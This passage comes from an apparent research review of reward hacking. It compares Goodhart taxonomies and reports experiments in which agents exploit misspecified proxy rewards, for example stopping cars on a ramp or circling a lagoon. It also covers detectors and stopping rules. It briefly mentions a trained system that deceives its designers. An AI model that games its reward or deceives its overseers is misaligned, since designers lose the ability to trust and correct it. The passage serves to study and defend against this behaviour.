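| The best proxy | The objective that the designer states | Gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| The stated objective | The code that runs | Tampering | Causal |
| The code | The objective that the agent's behaviour reveals | Robustness problems, such as unsafe exploration | None |

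Krakovna and Kumar were unsure how adversarial failure fits, because an adversary can exploit a gap at any of the first three stages. They suggested one specific case, in which training produces a system that has its own objective and deceives its designers. They were also unsure about the line between regressional and extremal failure, since a badly chosen formalism could be systematically wrong and cause extremal failure.

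They classify the boat race as extremal, with a change of regime. In their account, following the track is a local maximum of the score, meaning that small changes to it don't help, while circling in the lagoon is the global maximum. The miniature race supports this up to a point. Let p be the probability of staying on the course and q the probability of staying in the lagoon. With a lagoon reward of 3, the proxy return is

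[2p(2 − q) + 6q(1 − p)] / (3 − p − q)

If p is 1 and q is below ¾, lowering p slightly reduces this return, so an algorithm that changed the probabilities in small steps would keep the boat on the course. But in terms of occupancies there is no separate peak, because the proxy return rises all the way along a straight edge from the racer to the looper. Even a small shift in occupancy along that edge requires the boat to stay in the lagoon once it gets there, which means a large change in q for a racer that usually leaves.

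Krakovna and Kumar describe side effects differently. Their example is a proxy that ignores whether a vase gets broken. The best outcome maximizes the proxy, but so do many outcomes in which the vase is broken. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system fits neither description. The best state has a proxy value of 10, well below the maximum of 14.1, and the robot can raise the proxy from there in small steps by reducing diversity. Breaking the vase, by contrast, doesn't raise the proxy in Krakovna and Kumar's example. A small penalty for side effects is therefore enough to protect the vase, but it may not outweigh the robot's gain from reducing diversity.

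### Kinds of mistake in the formula

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, classified proxies by how their formulas differ from the true reward. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2022, before the definition of hackability, and doesn't cite the taxonomy. They distinguish three types:

- *Misweighting* means that the proxy has the same ingredients as the true reward but gives them the wrong weights. A traffic proxy might penalise acceleration too little, for instance, and so allow too much pollution.
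- *Ontological* misspecification means that the proxy uses different ingredients to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time for congestion.
- *Scope* misspecification means that the proxy covers only some places or times. If a city monitors speed only on highways, for example, congestion may move to local streets.

Pan and colleagues built nine proxies for four environments: traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly tested the effect of enlarging the neural network that controlled the agent. The table shows how many proxies led to a fall in the true reward, and how many of those falls came with a sudden change in behaviour, which they call a phase transition.

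| Type | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the traffic environment, smaller networks let the self-driving cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop them on the ramp. In the pandemic environment, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but did political damage that the proxy ignored. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting. Its true score improved with network size because larger networks flew better, so the plane survived longer and passed more checkpoints.

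Nine proxies are too few to rank the types by danger, and the types overlap. Pan and colleagues class the proxy that ignores political cost as ontological, but leaving a term out of the reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The results also depend on how optimisation is measured. Another Riverraid proxy, which underweights smooth movement, did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell.

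In the glucose environment, Pan and colleagues considered a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment, so they used health risk as the proxy and expected cost as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after savings on emergency visits. Laidlaw and colleagues later did roughly the reverse, using health as the true reward and a proxy that put too much weight on cost. Swapping the goal and the proxy could change the verdict on Goodharting or on the comparison with a reference policy, but not on hackability.

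Pan and colleagues also checked whether hacking occurs only when the proxy correlates poorly with the true reward. They measured the correlation over 30 runs each of a policy from early in training and the policy with the highest proxy reward. In most cases it was clearly positive, even where hacking occurred. The exception was average speed in the merging problem, where it was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for average speed in a similar merging problem, but they measured it over individual states and actions from human-like driving instead of whole runs of a trained agent. The taxonomy allows either approach, because Garrabrant's "worlds" could be moments, runs or policies.

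As a safeguard, Pan and colleagues proposed comparing each new policy with a trusted one that people had checked. This resembles the later use of a reference policy, and they thank Laidlaw for comments on the paper. Their detectors measured how far a policy's action probabilities were from the trusted policy's. A detector that averaged these differences gave a bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one 81% and 89% of the time for two misweighted traffic proxies. For two ontological proxies, the figures were 53% and 45%, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that used the range of the differences reached 88% on the pandemic proxy, where the averaging detector had failed. With only five test problems, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that knowing what is wrong with a proxy could help in choosing a detector.

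### Choosing a remedy

The main drawback of dropping the causes is that a designer no longer knows what to repair. Garrabrant gives different advice for each category, and some of it conflicts. Choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still best when noise is the only problem, but not when the failure is extremal. Under noise, a second measure with independent errors can show the true value of the chosen option. When the failure is causal, a designer can choose between existing options instead of acting to raise the proxy.

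One defence against adversarial failure is to keep the proxy secret, as when an employer doesn't tell employees how it will evaluate them. Garrabrant doubts that secrecy would work against a superintelligent adversary. The only other suggestion is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have no room to influence the result. For example, someone who wants to go to Mars could look for the fastest way to get there, in the hope that any plan with a hidden purpose would be slower. Garrabrant says this is not a good plan, partly because the fastest trip would probably involve an acceleration that kills the passengers, so optimising harder to defeat an adversary makes extremal failure worse.

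Similarly, the school can't tell from the returns (3, 0) which remedy to try for its third teaching plan. A second set of examiners would reveal random marking errors, but not dictated answers. Keeping the evaluation secret might stop the pupils from cheating, but it would not improve a plan that consists only of practice questions.

The formal work offers a remedy that doesn't depend on the cause. If the school stops at the second plan, its pupils get a true return of 2, whatever went wrong with the third. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule and the penalty in *Correlated Proxies* both work this way. Their guarantees require a measure of how well the proxy matches the goal, but not an explanation of the mismatch. Both methods can fail against an adversary who adapts, because pupils who learn that the school relies on exam scores may start cheating under the second plan too. They can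 also miss improvements that a diagnosis would have saved, for example by stopping a boat that was about to win the race.

The definitions also make it possible to prove results such as Skalse and colleagues' theorem about all policies, and to distinguish a small drop in true reward from a large one. The taxonomy contains no such theorem or scale. Before a system fails, a limit on the possible harm is more useful to the designer than a list of causes, because there is no failure to diagnose. After a failure, the designer already knows that the proxy was hackable and has to find out why, so the four categories are still the better guide.
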